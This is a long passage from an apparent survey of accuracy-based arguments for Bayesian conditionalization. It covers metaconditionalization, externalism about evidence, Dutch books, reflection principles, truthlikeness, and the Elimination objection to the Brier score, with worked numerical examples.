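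a_E(A) = c(A | L(E)).

You learn nothing if and only if you are in the bad case, so conditionalizing on having learned nothing takes your credence to 0. Matthias Hild had earlier defended the same rule as "auto-epistemic conditionalization". Nilanjan Das named it "metaconditionalization", the name used here.

The rule agrees with ordinary conditionalization if the propositions you might learn form a partition and whatever you learn is true. Schoenfield shows that these two assumptions both hold exactly when, for every E you might learn, you are certain in advance that you will learn E if and only if E is true.

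That is a lot to be certain of. In Schoenfield's example, you are about to turn on the radio, and you might learn that it is raining in Singapore. But it could be raining there without your learning it. Perhaps you would really learn only that the radio is reporting rain, but it could report rain while you hear only static. Perhaps, then, you would learn only that you are having an experience as of hearing the report. But experiences have details, such as a newsreader's British accent or a slight pause before "Singapore", which you could learn about but could also fail to notice. For the two rules to agree, you would have to be certain that you only ever learn about your own experience, and that you never miss any feature of it that you could have learned.

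### How the evidence reaches you

Overlapping evidence does not always make a difference to the credences you care about. The credence that metaconditionalization gives to a world w is proportional to

c(w) × (the chance of learning E if w is actual).

Ordinary conditionalization leaves out the second factor, which is harmless if that factor is the same for every world in E.

*Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) describes one case where the factor is the same and another where it is not. In the first, adapted to the three boxes, you sneak a look into a box if you get the chance, and the box is chosen without regard to where the prize is. You might learn that box 1 is empty or that box 2 is, and both can be true. But you are as likely to find box 1 empty if the prize is in box 2 as if it is in box 3, so if you find it empty, both rules give boxes 2 and 3 a credence of 1/2 each.

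The second case is the Monty Hall problem. A host who knows where the prize is must open an empty box other than box 2, and tosses a coin if boxes 1 and 3 are both empty. The host is certain to open box 1 if the prize is in box 3, but has only an even chance of opening it if the prize is in box 2. The rules now give different results.

| Credences once the host has opened a box | Brier score, prize in box 1 or 3 | Brier score, prize in box 2 | Expected score |
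|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule: 1/2 in box 2, 1/2 in the other closed box | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Metaconditionalization: 1/3 in box 2, 2/3 in the other closed box | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The ordinary rule not only scores poorly here but, worse, raises your credence in box 2 from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever box the host opens. Gallow borrows from Salow a way to exploit this. Suppose you would like to believe that you are popular, and your credence that you are is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup other than cup 2. If you conditionalize only on the fact that this cup is empty, your credence that you are popular rises to 1/2. Repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Gallow calls this self-delusion, which seems right.

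A defender of conditionalization has a good reply to the host and friend cases. When you learn that box 1 is empty, you also notice that the host has shown you box 1, or at least that your own credences have changed in a particular way. Once you count that as part of your evidence, the things you might learn form a partition again, and ordinary conditionalization gives box 2 a credence of 1/3. The problem then arises only when you cannot tell what your evidence is.

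### Can you be unsure what your evidence is?

Philosophers who think there are such cases call themselves externalists about evidence. Their best-known example is Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock, and Carr works through a simple version. Jane will glance at a clock with no marks on its face, whose minute hand moves in one-minute steps. She considers all 720 possible readings equally probable. If the clock reads 4:21, she learns only that it reads 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22, and every other reading has the same one-minute margin.

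Conditionalizing on that evidence gives each of the three readings a credence of 1/3. Jane is then unsure what her evidence is, because if the clock had read 4:20, her evidence would have been different. Metaconditionalization instead makes her certain that it is 4:21, because that is the only reading at which she learns exactly "4:20, 4:21 or 4:22". Her Brier score over the possible readings is then 0, compared with 2/3 for ordinary conditionalization. But it seems implausible that someone with blurred vision could work out the exact time by following a rule.

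Das argued in 2019 that any accuracy-based argument for conditionalizing an initial prior on one's total evidence must assume that the believer is certain, before she has any empirical evidence, that her evidence will contain only truths and that she will always have perfect introspective access to it. Someone who thinks that evidence can include substantial facts about the external world, such as the colour of a wall, cannot accept this assumption.

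Schoenfield reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any particular theory of evidence. Whichever facts one takes to determine the credences that are rational for a person, the possibilities can be partitioned according to those facts. By the theorem for partitions, the plan with the highest expected accuracy makes the person certain of the true member of that partition. So if rationality requires maximizing expected accuracy, there is a class of propositions that a rational person is certain of exactly when they are true. The result also covers Jeffrey's cases of uncertain evidence. If experience merely shifts some of a person's credences, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that those shifts have occurred, not to follow Jeffrey's rule.

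Schoenfield leaves open whether to accept the infallible certainties or to deny that rational plans are the ones that maximize expected accuracy. Salow concludes from the self-delusion case that externalism is false. Gallow thinks externalists should keep their view of evidence and give up conditionalization.

### Can you follow the better-scoring plan?

An obvious complaint about the plan in the wall example is that you can't carry it out, because in the bad case you have no evidence that you are in it, and so can't tell that you should move to 0.

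Greaves and Wallace require a plan to give you the same credences in any two worlds where you learn the same thing, which excludes the perfectly accurate plan of being certain of every truth. Metaconditionalization passes that test, because you learn different things in the good case and the bad case. Aaron Bronfman proposes a stricter test, on which only plans that a person can competently execute are candidates. Schoenfield objects that people can be wrong about their abilities. Suppose you reasonably but falsely believe that, whatever you see, you will be certain your child is the best player on the team. If your beliefs about your abilities settle which plans are candidates, you must then be certain of it, even when the evidence indicates that the child is mediocre and you can recognise this.

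She adds that the theorem describes an ideal processor of information, who need not have more information than you do. Conditionalizing and metaconditionalizing are both operations on the proposition learned. To metaconditionalize when you learn E, you form the proposition that you learned E and conditionalize on that.

There is another reason to doubt that inability favours the ordinary rule. Conditionalizing on what you learn already requires you to respond differently to the two cases, since you must end up with credence 1 in the good case and 1/2 in the bad case. If you can do that, you don't need sharper eyesight to end up at 0 instead of 1/2 in the bad case.

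Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, distinguishes following a rule from adopting it, which means only planning to follow it. A believer who adopts a rule may still make mistakes in applying it. In the clock case, she might take her evidence to be "4:21, 4:22 or 4:23" and conditionalize on the wrong proposition. Schoenfield proved that following metaconditionalization has the highest expected accuracy, but not that adopting it does.

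The wall example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, whichever rule you adopt, there is a chance r that you will respond in the good case as if you had learned nothing, and that you never make the opposite mistake. The last column is for a plan that allows for such errors. Under this plan, if you find that you are responding as if you had learned nothing, you adopt a credence of r/(1 + r) in the good case, which is your prior conditional on your responding that way.

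| Chance r of missing the good case | Expected penalty: ordinary rule | Expected penalty: metaconditionalization | Expected penalty: allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

If you would miss the good case more than a third of the time, adopting the ordinary rule is better than adopting metaconditionalization, so externalists can resist the simplest form of the argument against them. But the plan that allows for errors beats the ordinary rule unless you miss the good case every time and so never respond to the wall. Schultheis proves a similar general result. If you are confident enough that you would succeed in following metaconditionalization, you will expect to be more accurate by adopting a modified version of it than by adopting ordinary conditionalization. She concludes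 that externalists do have to choose between conditionalization and the accuracy programme, even though the usual argument for this is flawed.

Gallow's replacement for conditionalization also starts from the idea that you may foresee responding wrongly to your evidence. It has the highest expected accuracy of the updating rules he thinks an externalist should regard as available, and it agrees with conditionalization whenever you are certain to get evidence that entails what your evidence is. It also guarantees that your present credence in any proposition equals the credence you expect to have later, so no sequence of cups could be certain to make you think you are popular.

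### Two attempts to keep uncertainty about evidence

Carr traces the problem to how Greaves and Wallace set up the choice. They score a credence function at every world, including worlds where you don't adopt it, but they fix the evidence at each world as the evidence you get there. Carr calls this an unmotivated hybrid and proposes treating evidence the way they treat credences. The possibilities are then pairs of a world and a piece of evidence, and the evidence in a pair need not be what you would receive in that world.

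In the clock example, this lets us pair the evidence "4:20, 4:21 or 4:22" with each of the three readings. If Jane starts with equal credence in every such pair, the best-scoring plan leaves her with credence 1/3 in each reading, so the accuracy argument no longer rules out her being unsure of her evidence.

The proposal doesn't restore conditionalization in general. The wall example has three pairs, since "nothing" can go with either case and "this is the good case" only with the good one. If you divide the good case's credence of 1/2 evenly between its two pairs, then learning nothing should lower your credence in the good case to 1/3. To stay at 1/2, you would have to be certain beforehand that you would not learn you were in the good case. The pairs are also hard to interpret. Jane knows that if the clock reads 4:20, she will not receive the evidence that goes with 4:21, yet the calculation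 gives that combination positive weight. Carr presents the framework as a first step and says it needs a philosophical interpretation.

Zendejas Medina's *Just as Planned* questions what follows from the calculations rather than the calculations themselves. Lewis's argument and Greaves and Wallace's both depend on a requirement to carry out your plans, and he argues that, for an externalist, both rest on a misconception of that requirement. The wall example makes this plausible. Suppose you plan to have credence 0 if you are in the bad case, and you are in it, but you can't tell from your evidence that the plan's condition has been met. If your credence stays at 1/2, it seems harsh to accuse you of abandoning the plan, just as it would if you planned to phone your sister on her birthday but had no way of knowing the date. He also offers new arguments for conditionalization that allow uncertainty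 about evidence.

This is the most promising defence for an externalist, but it excuses you only from carrying out the plan to move to 0. An externalist who relies on it must still accept that this plan is the more accurate one, which is a substantial concession.

### Certainty about something false

Evidence can also be false. Rescorla calls a formulation of conditionalization factive if it assumes that the proposition you conditionalize on is true, as Ramsey's did when he wrote of "the fact observed". A non-factive formulation requires only that you have become certain of the proposition. Rescorla prefers non-factive formulations because people who apply the rule rarely have a guarantee that their evidence is true, and a factive norm does not cover the cases where it is false. For example, a statistician updates on a carbon-dating measurement that may be mistaken, and the players in an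 economist's model update on what they believe another player has done.

Becoming certain of something false undermines the expected-accuracy argument in the same way as overlapping evidence. In the original example, you are to learn whether the prize is in box 3. Suppose that if the prize is in box 3, there is a one in four chance that you will become certain it isn't. Given that you become certain box 3 is empty, the probabilities of the three boxes are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Planning to have those credences in that case has an expected Brier score of 0.444, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.458 for planning to conditionalize.

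A defender can answer that the rule only tells you how to arrange your other credences once you have become certain of the evidence, not that you should become certain. But accuracy doesn't straightforwardly support even this. Suppose the boxes have the lottery priors of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, the chance of error is still one in four, and your new credence in box 3 is fixed at 0. If you score only the three boxes, a credence of about 0.72 in box 1 has the best expected Brier score, but conditionalization requires 0.75.

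Lewis's Dutch book also fails to guarantee a loss when the evidence is false. Suppose you hold the rival plan, the prize is in box 2, and you wrongly become certain that it is in box 3. You keep the 0.50 you received for the conditional bet, the bookmaker never sells that bet back to you, and you win the side bet, so you end up 7/12 ahead.

Rescorla closed this gap with an improved Dutch book, in which the bookmaker offers the same later bets whatever you become certain of. One contract is enough to make such a book against the rival plan. Its holder receives 5 if the prize is in box 1, pays 7 if it is in box 2, and receives 2 if it is in box 3. With credence 1/3 in each box, you value the contract at 0, so you will give it away. Your later credences in boxes 1, 2 and 3 will be either (3/4, 1/4, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Either way you will value the contract at 2, and the bookmaker will sell it back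 to you at that price. You lose 2 wherever the prize is, whether or not your new certainty is true.

### Pettigrew's extension of the dominance argument

The contract works because your prior is not a weighted average of the credences you might end up with. If it were, the value you now assign to any contract would be the same weighted average of the values you might later assign to it, so it could not be lower than all of them. The central norm in Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020) is the general reflection principle from Williams's argument, which requires your prior to be such an average.

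Conditionalization follows by the same derivation as before, which needs two assumptions about evidence. The propositions you might become certain of must exclude one another, and your later credences must give probability 1 to whichever one you become certain of. That proposition does not have to be true.

Pettigrew argues for the principle from accuracy as well as from bets. As in his work with Briggs, he adds up inaccuracies and assumes an additive, continuous and strictly proper measure. This time he compares strategies at every combination of a world and a possible later credence function, including combinations in which you are certain of a falsehood. He proves that some alternative does better at all of these combinations if and only if you violate the principle.

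One such alternative to the rival plan has a prior of 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35 for boxes 1, 2 and 3. Where the rival plan later assigns 3/4, 1/4 and 0, the alternative assigns 0.69, 0.31 and 0. Where the rival plan assigns certainty to box 3, the alternative assigns 0, 0.05 and 0.95.

| Total Brier score | You respond to "box 1 or box 2": rival plan | Alternative | You respond to "box 3": rival plan | Alternative |
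|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize in box 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 2.67 | 2.47 |
| Prize in box 2 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Prize in box 3 | 2.29 | 2.21 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

To dominate your strategy, the alternative cannot become certain of box 3 when you learn that the prize is there. If it did, its later credences would score the same as yours throughout the last two columns, so its prior would have to be more accurate than yours in all three worlds, which is impossible because your prior obeys the axioms. In the original dominance argument, the better strategy became certain of box 3 just as you did, but here no strategy that becomes certain of what you do can dominate yours. A believer who treats her new certainties as given, as the non-factive rule does, can fairly ask why she should be compared with strategies that lack them.

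The principle is also weaker than it sounds, because the weights need not match your credences about which credences you will end up with. If your credence that a prize is in box 3 is 1/3, and you have a one in four chance of missing it if it is there, then as a conditionalizer your expected later credence that it is there is only 1/4. You satisfy Pettigrew's principle but violate the one Gallow defends, which requires your present credence to equal your expected later credence.

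The argument also does not help with overlapping evidence, which Pettigrew excludes by assumption. In the host example, the ordinary rule leaves you with credence 1/2 in box 2 whatever happens. Your prior credence of 1/3 is not a weighted average of 1/2 and 1/2, so the ordinary rule violates the principle.

Reflection principles have a poor reputation because of cases like the drinker who knows that alcohol will make him overconfident. Pettigrew replies that his version only says that the earlier and later credences are jointly irrational, which is true if a drug will distort the later ones. He is less sure about a case in which your evidence permits two different credence functions. You hold the more extreme one in the evening, when you are tired, and you know that after a night's sleep you will hold the milder one without having learned anything. Each is permissible, so if the pair is irrational,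 the fault must lie in the change from one to the other. Pettigrew has no firm view on whether that change is irrational, and he leaves the reader to decide whether the case defeats the principle and the argument for conditionalization that rests on it.

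## Whether proper measures capture the value of beliefs

All the accuracy arguments for conditionalization use strictly proper measures of accuracy, and some use squared distance specifically. Two objections to this choice each describe a pair of belief states, one of which seems plainly better than the other, although common proper measures give it a worse or equal score.

### Closeness to the truth

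Suppose the three boxes stand in a row and the prize is in box 1. You have credence 1/2 in box 1 and 1/2 in box 2, while your sister has 1/2 in box 1 and 1/2 in box 3. You both have a Brier score of 0.5, but your mistake seems smaller because box 2 is next to the prize. Philosophers call this kind of closeness truthlikeness, or verisimilitude.

Joyce discussed a similar worry. Suppose Copernicus was as confident that the earth moves in a circle as Kepler was that it moves in an ellipse. Both were strictly wrong, but Kepler was closer to the truth. Joyce replied that Kepler's false belief would have led him to many true ones, such as that the earth's distance from the sun varies, so his beliefs as a whole would still be more accurate than Copernicus's.

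Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, tests this reply by counting how many propositions each believer gets right. If the prize is in box 1, someone certain of box 2 is right about "box 1 or box 2" and wrong about "box 1 or box 3", and the reverse holds for someone certain of box 3. Each is right about four of the eight propositions. If every proposition counts equally, no false world is closer to the truth than another. Greaves and Wallace had suggested giving some propositions more weight, but Oddie argues that no reasonable weighting will help.

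His argument uses a principle called Strict Proximity, which has two parts:

- **Weak Proximity:** Suppose you give positive credence to every world in A and to no others. If w is one of the worlds in A closest to the actual world, then being certain of w is at least as accurate as having your credences.
- **Substitution:** Suppose you give some credence to w and none to w′, and you move all of w's credence to w′. Your accuracy stays the same if the two worlds are equally close to the actual world, and it increases if w′ is closer.

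The Brier score violates the first part. If the prize is in box 2, boxes 1 and 3 are equally close to it. A credence of 1/2 in each scores 1.5, but certainty in box 1 scores 2.

### Oddie's proof

Oddie assumes that a measure adds up weighted penalties for individual credences and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, so that credence x in a truth gets the same penalty as credence 1 − x in a falsehood. Let 1 be the penalty for certainty in a falsehood and i the penalty for a credence of 1/2. If your credence is 1/2, strict propriety requires you to expect a lower penalty from it than from a credence of 0. You expect i from the first and 1/2 from the second, so i is less than 1/2, and two half-sized errors together get a smaller penalty than one full-sized error.

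Suppose the day is hot and rainy. "Hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" each get one thing wrong, while "cold and dry" gets both wrong. Anna is certain of "hot and dry", and Ben divides his credence equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Anna's penalty is 0 for "hot" and 1 for "rainy", while Ben's is i for each. Oddie gives these two propositions the same weight λ because they are equally close to the truth and have the same structure. Anna's weighted penalties for them add up to λ and Ben's to 2iλ, which is less if λ is above 0.

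Every other proposition on which their penalties differ belongs to a similar pair. Ben is therefore more accurate, contrary to Weak Proximity, unless all these propositions have zero weight. That leads to trouble however the weights work:

- If the weights depend on which world is actual, Oddie requires propositions closer to the truth to have more weight. "Hot" must then outweigh "dry", so they cannot both have zero weight.
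- If the weights are the same in every world, and equal for propositions with the same structure, the only weight that makes a difference falls on "it is hot if and only if it is rainy" and its negation. Someone certain of "cold and dry" would then be perfectly accurate and Anna completely inaccurate.

Oddie shows that allowing infinite penalties doesn't remove the conflict. He leaves open whether a measure that doesn't add up penalties could avoid it, but he thinks this is unlikely.

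### Building closeness into a proper measure

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Proximity is too strong because it implies that nothing matters except your credence in the actual world and the closeness of the other worlds you take seriously. Proper measures also favour spreading credence evenly over falsehoods, and you can value both that and closeness.

Schoenfield proposes putting the weight on the propositions that determine distance. For boxes in a row, these include "box 1" and "box 1 or box 2", which limit how far along the row the prize can be. If the prize is in box 1, your squared penalties for the two propositions are now 0.25 and 0, and your sister's are 0.25 and 0.25. You are therefore more accurate than she is, as you should be. Schoenfield proves that, for distances like these and those in the weather example, measures weighted in this way favour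 the closer credences when other things are equal.

The drawback is that evenness can outweigh closeness. The next table adapts one of her examples to five boxes in a row, with the prize in box 3. The penalty adds up the squared errors for "box 1", "boxes 1 to 2", "boxes 1 to 3" and "boxes 1 to 4".

| Credences in boxes 1 to 5 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.05, 0, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.91, 0.01, 0, 0.03, 0.05 | 1.68 |

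The first set has more credence next to the prize and less at the far end, but it scores worse. Its extra credence in box 2 increases an already large error about whether the prize is in the first two boxes.

Plain distance with the same weights would rank the first set higher, but it is not proper. Schoenfield describes someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one. If accuracy is measured by plain distance, this person would expect to become more accurate by moving the 0.1 from one planet to seven, without any evidence for seven. This is a good reason to prefer the proper measure, even though it ranks some cases awkwardly.

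Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also rejects Proximity and uses fixed weights, but the weights depend on the interests of the believer or of whoever is assessing her. Suppose it will be rainy and windy, and a forecaster has credence 0.1 in this and 0.3 in each of the other three combinations. She then rules out "neither" and conditionalizes. Her credences in rain and in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, but her credence that there will be both or neither, which is also true, falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Whether she has become more accurate depends on which of these questions matters. Dunn thus gives up the idea that accuracy is independent of anyone's interests.

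Both replies are compatible with conditionalization, provided that every proposition keeps some weight. Fixed positive weights preserve strict propriety, so Greaves and Wallace's theorem still applies. If a proposition had no weight, you could plan to adopt any credence in it without lowering your expected accuracy, so Dunn recommends very small weights, rather than zero, for propositions nobody cares about.

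Schoenfield proved her results only for particular kinds of distance. McCutcheon's *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* shows that for any distance between finitely many worlds, some strictly proper measure favours closeness in a similar sense. His measure treats each pair of worlds in turn as a single possibility and applies the logarithmic score to the result. Closer pairs get more weight, so mistaking a world for a nearby one is penalized less. The penalties can be infinite, and he leaves open whether a bounded measure would also work.

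### Weights that depend on the truth

Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, tries to keep more of Oddie's principle. He sets the weights only once the truth is known, and scores only mutually exclusive propositions, such as the four combinations in the weather example. He also drops the requirement that closer propositions have more weight. When the day is hot and rainy, he gives positive weight to that combination and to "cold and dry", and no weight to "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", which are each half right. Anna and Ben then tie, which satisfies Weak Proximity.

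He also doubts that Strict Proximity always holds. If a house contains 90 human legs, a guess of 91 is numerically closer than a guess of 92, but 92 may be the better guess because people usually have two legs.

However, a measure whose weights change with the truth is not strictly proper. Suppose the two positive weights are equal, and you have credence 1/4 in each combination. Whatever the weather, your squared errors on the actual combination and its opposite add up to 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. If you had credence 1/2 in all four, which is incoherent, they would add up to 0.5. The incoherent credences therefore strongly dominate the coherent ones. Other weights can avoid this result, but the measure is still not strictly proper. Mărginean thus gives up strict propriety, which the arguments for conditionalization require, so Schoenfield's solution is better for anyone who wants to keep those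 arguments.

If Oddie's principle were correct, it would undermine Greaves and Wallace's argument, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's derivation, Briggs and Pettigrew's dominance argument, and Oddie's own 1997 defence of conditionalization. Greaves and Wallace would keep only their more general rule, quasi-conditionalization. Lewis's Dutch book and Brown's theorem would be unaffected, since neither uses a measure of accuracy. But the principle is hard to accept. It requires that being certain of one falsehood be no worse than dividing one's confidence evenly between two falsehoods equally close to the truth, and Dunn is right that the certain believer seems to have overcommitted herself.

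### Ruling out a falsehood

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis raised the second objection in 2016. Suppose the prize is in box 1, but you think boxes 2 and 3 are much more likely. You learn that box 3 is empty and conditionalize.

| | Credences in boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.215 | 2.303 |
| After | 0.18, 0.82, 0 | 1.339 | 1.705 |

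You have eliminated a falsehood and learned nothing that favours box 2 over box 1, yet your Brier score is worse. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis propose a condition called Elimination to exclude such results. Elimination requires your accuracy to increase whenever you reduce your credence in a false member of a partition to zero and keep the ratios among the others. They later exempt cases where your credence in the truth is zero.

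The problem can persist through a long inquiry. Suppose a detective starts with ten innocent suspects and one guilty one, and thinks each innocent suspect three times as likely to be guilty as the real culprit. As she clears the innocent suspects one by one, her Brier score rises from 1.03 to 1.125, then drops to 0 when she clears the last.

Defenders of the Brier score can answer that she expected to become more accurate at each step. Lewis and Fallis agree, but ask whether she actually did. Strict propriety can't settle this, because some strictly proper functions measure accuracy poorly, such as one that gives almost all the weight to whether squirrels eat nuts.

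In *Decreasing accuracy through learning*, Schwarz considers avoiding the problem by requiring everyone to start with equal credence in every world. He thinks conditionalizing would then never increase inaccuracy, but he rejects the requirement because people with such priors can't learn from experience. The coin tosses in Edgington's objection illustrate this. Schwarz finds some reassurance about the Brier score, though. If you only ever conditionalize from a sensible prior, the problem arises only in worlds that your prior treated as less likely than some alternative.

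### Dunn's answer

Dunn denies that eliminating a falsehood always improves your beliefs. Suppose A, B and C are all true, and you have credence 0.8 that only A is false and 0.19 that only A is true. The remaining credence is divided equally among the other three combinations in which A is true. When you learn A, you become certain of one truth, but your credence in each of the other two, B and C, falls from 0.81 to 0.03.

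Lewis and Fallis reply that this case is about truthlikeness, and they intend Elimination to apply only to accuracy. With three murder suspects, neither false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other, so truthlikeness makes no difference. Dunn answers that in such cases too much credence has moved to a single falsehood. In the boxes example, your credence in box 2 rises by 0.37 and your credence in box 1 by only 0.08.

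Lewis and Fallis prefer to compare ratios. Both credences grew by the same factor, so they see no loss that could offset the gain from eliminating box 3. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, replies that their principle depends on this way of measuring the impact of evidence. He formulates a different principle linking evidence to accuracy, which the Brier score satisfies, and argues that Lewis and Fallis's principle needs further justification.

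Betting gives a definite sense in which you are worse off. Suppose someone offers you a bet on each box that pays 1, at a price chosen at random between 0 and 1, and you buy whenever the price is below your credence. If your credence in a false proposition is x, your average loss is x²/2, a result of Mark Schervish's that Schoenfield uses to defend evenness. If your credence in a truth is x, the average gain you miss is (1 − x)²/2. Added up across the boxes, these amounts equal half your Brier score, and the total rises from about 0.61 to 0.67 when you learn that box 3 is empty. A different distribution of prices would favour a different measure, so this doesn't prove that the Brier score is the right one. But it makes Elimination much less obvious than Lewis and Fallis suggest.

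### Can one measure support both norms?

Lewis and Fallis conclude more broadly that no measure in the literature supports both conditionalization and probabilism. The logarithmic score for the actual world satisfies Elimination and supports conditionalization, but it can't support probabilism, because assigning credence 1 to every world gets a perfect score. The usual measures that support probabilism violate Elimination.

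They also prove that every additive, continuous, strictly proper and symmetric measure violates Elimination. The proof uses the same inequality as Oddie's. If the prize is in box 1 and you move from credences of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 to 0, 1 and 0, you replace two penalties of i with one penalty of 1, so your inaccuracy increases. By continuity, it still increases if you begin with a tiny credence in box 1 and keep its ratio to your credence in box 2 fixed, whereas Elimination requires it to decrease.

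The claimed conflict depends on accepting Elimination. The theorems for both norms hold for the Brier score, and Lewis and Fallis don't dispute this. They deny that the Brier score measures accuracy, at least when we compare beliefs at different times.

Even if Elimination is correct, an asymmetric measure can avoid the conflict. One such measure applies Pettigrew's enhanced log score (−ln x + x for a truth, x for a falsehood) to the three propositions that name a single box, and adds a tenth of the squared error for each of the other five propositions. This measure is strictly proper and continuous, so it supports both norms. It also satisfies Elimination. When you rule out a box that had credence x, the logarithmic part falls by −ln(1 − x), which is at least x, while the squared-error part rises by at most 0.4x. In the boxes example, the total falls from 3.42 to 2.84.

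One drawback of this measure is that it treats "box 1" differently from "box 1 or box 2", and Lewis and Fallis consider symmetry a plausible part of what it means to measure accuracy. But the measure shows that someone who accepts Elimination can keep both norms by giving up symmetry.

If Elimination is correct, it most damages Leitgeb and Pettigrew's derivation, because they hold that only quadratic measures are legitimate. Greaves and Wallace can switch to the logarithmic score, since they already assume a probabilistic prior, but they must then compare only plans whose credences obey the probability axioms. The dominance argument is more vulnerable than theirs because it covers incoherent priors and plans, so it would need an asymmetric measure like the one above.

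### The argument from scientific progress

In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) argue that elimination cases are common in the history of science. In 1887, the Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. It did not distinguish the false hypothesis that the earth drags the ether along from the true one that there is no ether. Lewis and colleagues suppose that a well-informed scientist had a credence of 0.04 in no ether and 0.48 in each of the other two hypotheses. Conditionalizing on the result raises the scientist's Brier score from 1.38 to about 1.70, although the experiment seems a clear case of progress.

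They give similar examples from Foucault's work on the speed of light and Semmelweis's work on childbed fever. In each, the scientist ends up with a credence above 0.9 in a falsehood, so Dunn can say that the problem is overcommitment. To answer him, they add a case about autism, in which studies rule out a vaccine as a cause. The initial credences are 0.45 in the truth, 0.50 in a rival hypothesis and 0.05 in the vaccine hypothesis.

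Lewis and colleagues report that the Brier score rises from 0.555 to 0.562, but the rise comes from rounding the new credences. Without rounding, the score falls to 0.554. Initial credences of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 do give the result they want, with the score rising from 0.665 to 0.670 and a final credence of only 0.58 in the falsehood. They also give an artificial case with eleven hypotheses in which no credence rises much above 0.1, though inaccuracy increases by only about 0.00002.

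The historical examples make the objection more vivid, but the credences in them are stipulated, and the examples don't isolate the value of a scientist's beliefs immediately after the experiment. Much of the value of the Michelson–Morley result plausibly lay in the later work it prompted. A physicist who responded to it by becoming 92 percent confident that the earth drags the ether became more confident in a false hypothesis. The experiment can count as progress even if that physicist's beliefs became less accurate for a time.

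Lewis and colleagues conclude that either the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy or accuracy isn't the only thing that makes beliefs epistemically valuable. The first option has the same consequences as Elimination. The second would weaken every accuracy argument for conditionalization, whichever measure it uses. A plan with higher expected inaccuracy, or even a dominated strategy, might be better in some other respect. Defenders of these arguments would have to show that such an advantage could never compensate for the loss of accuracy.
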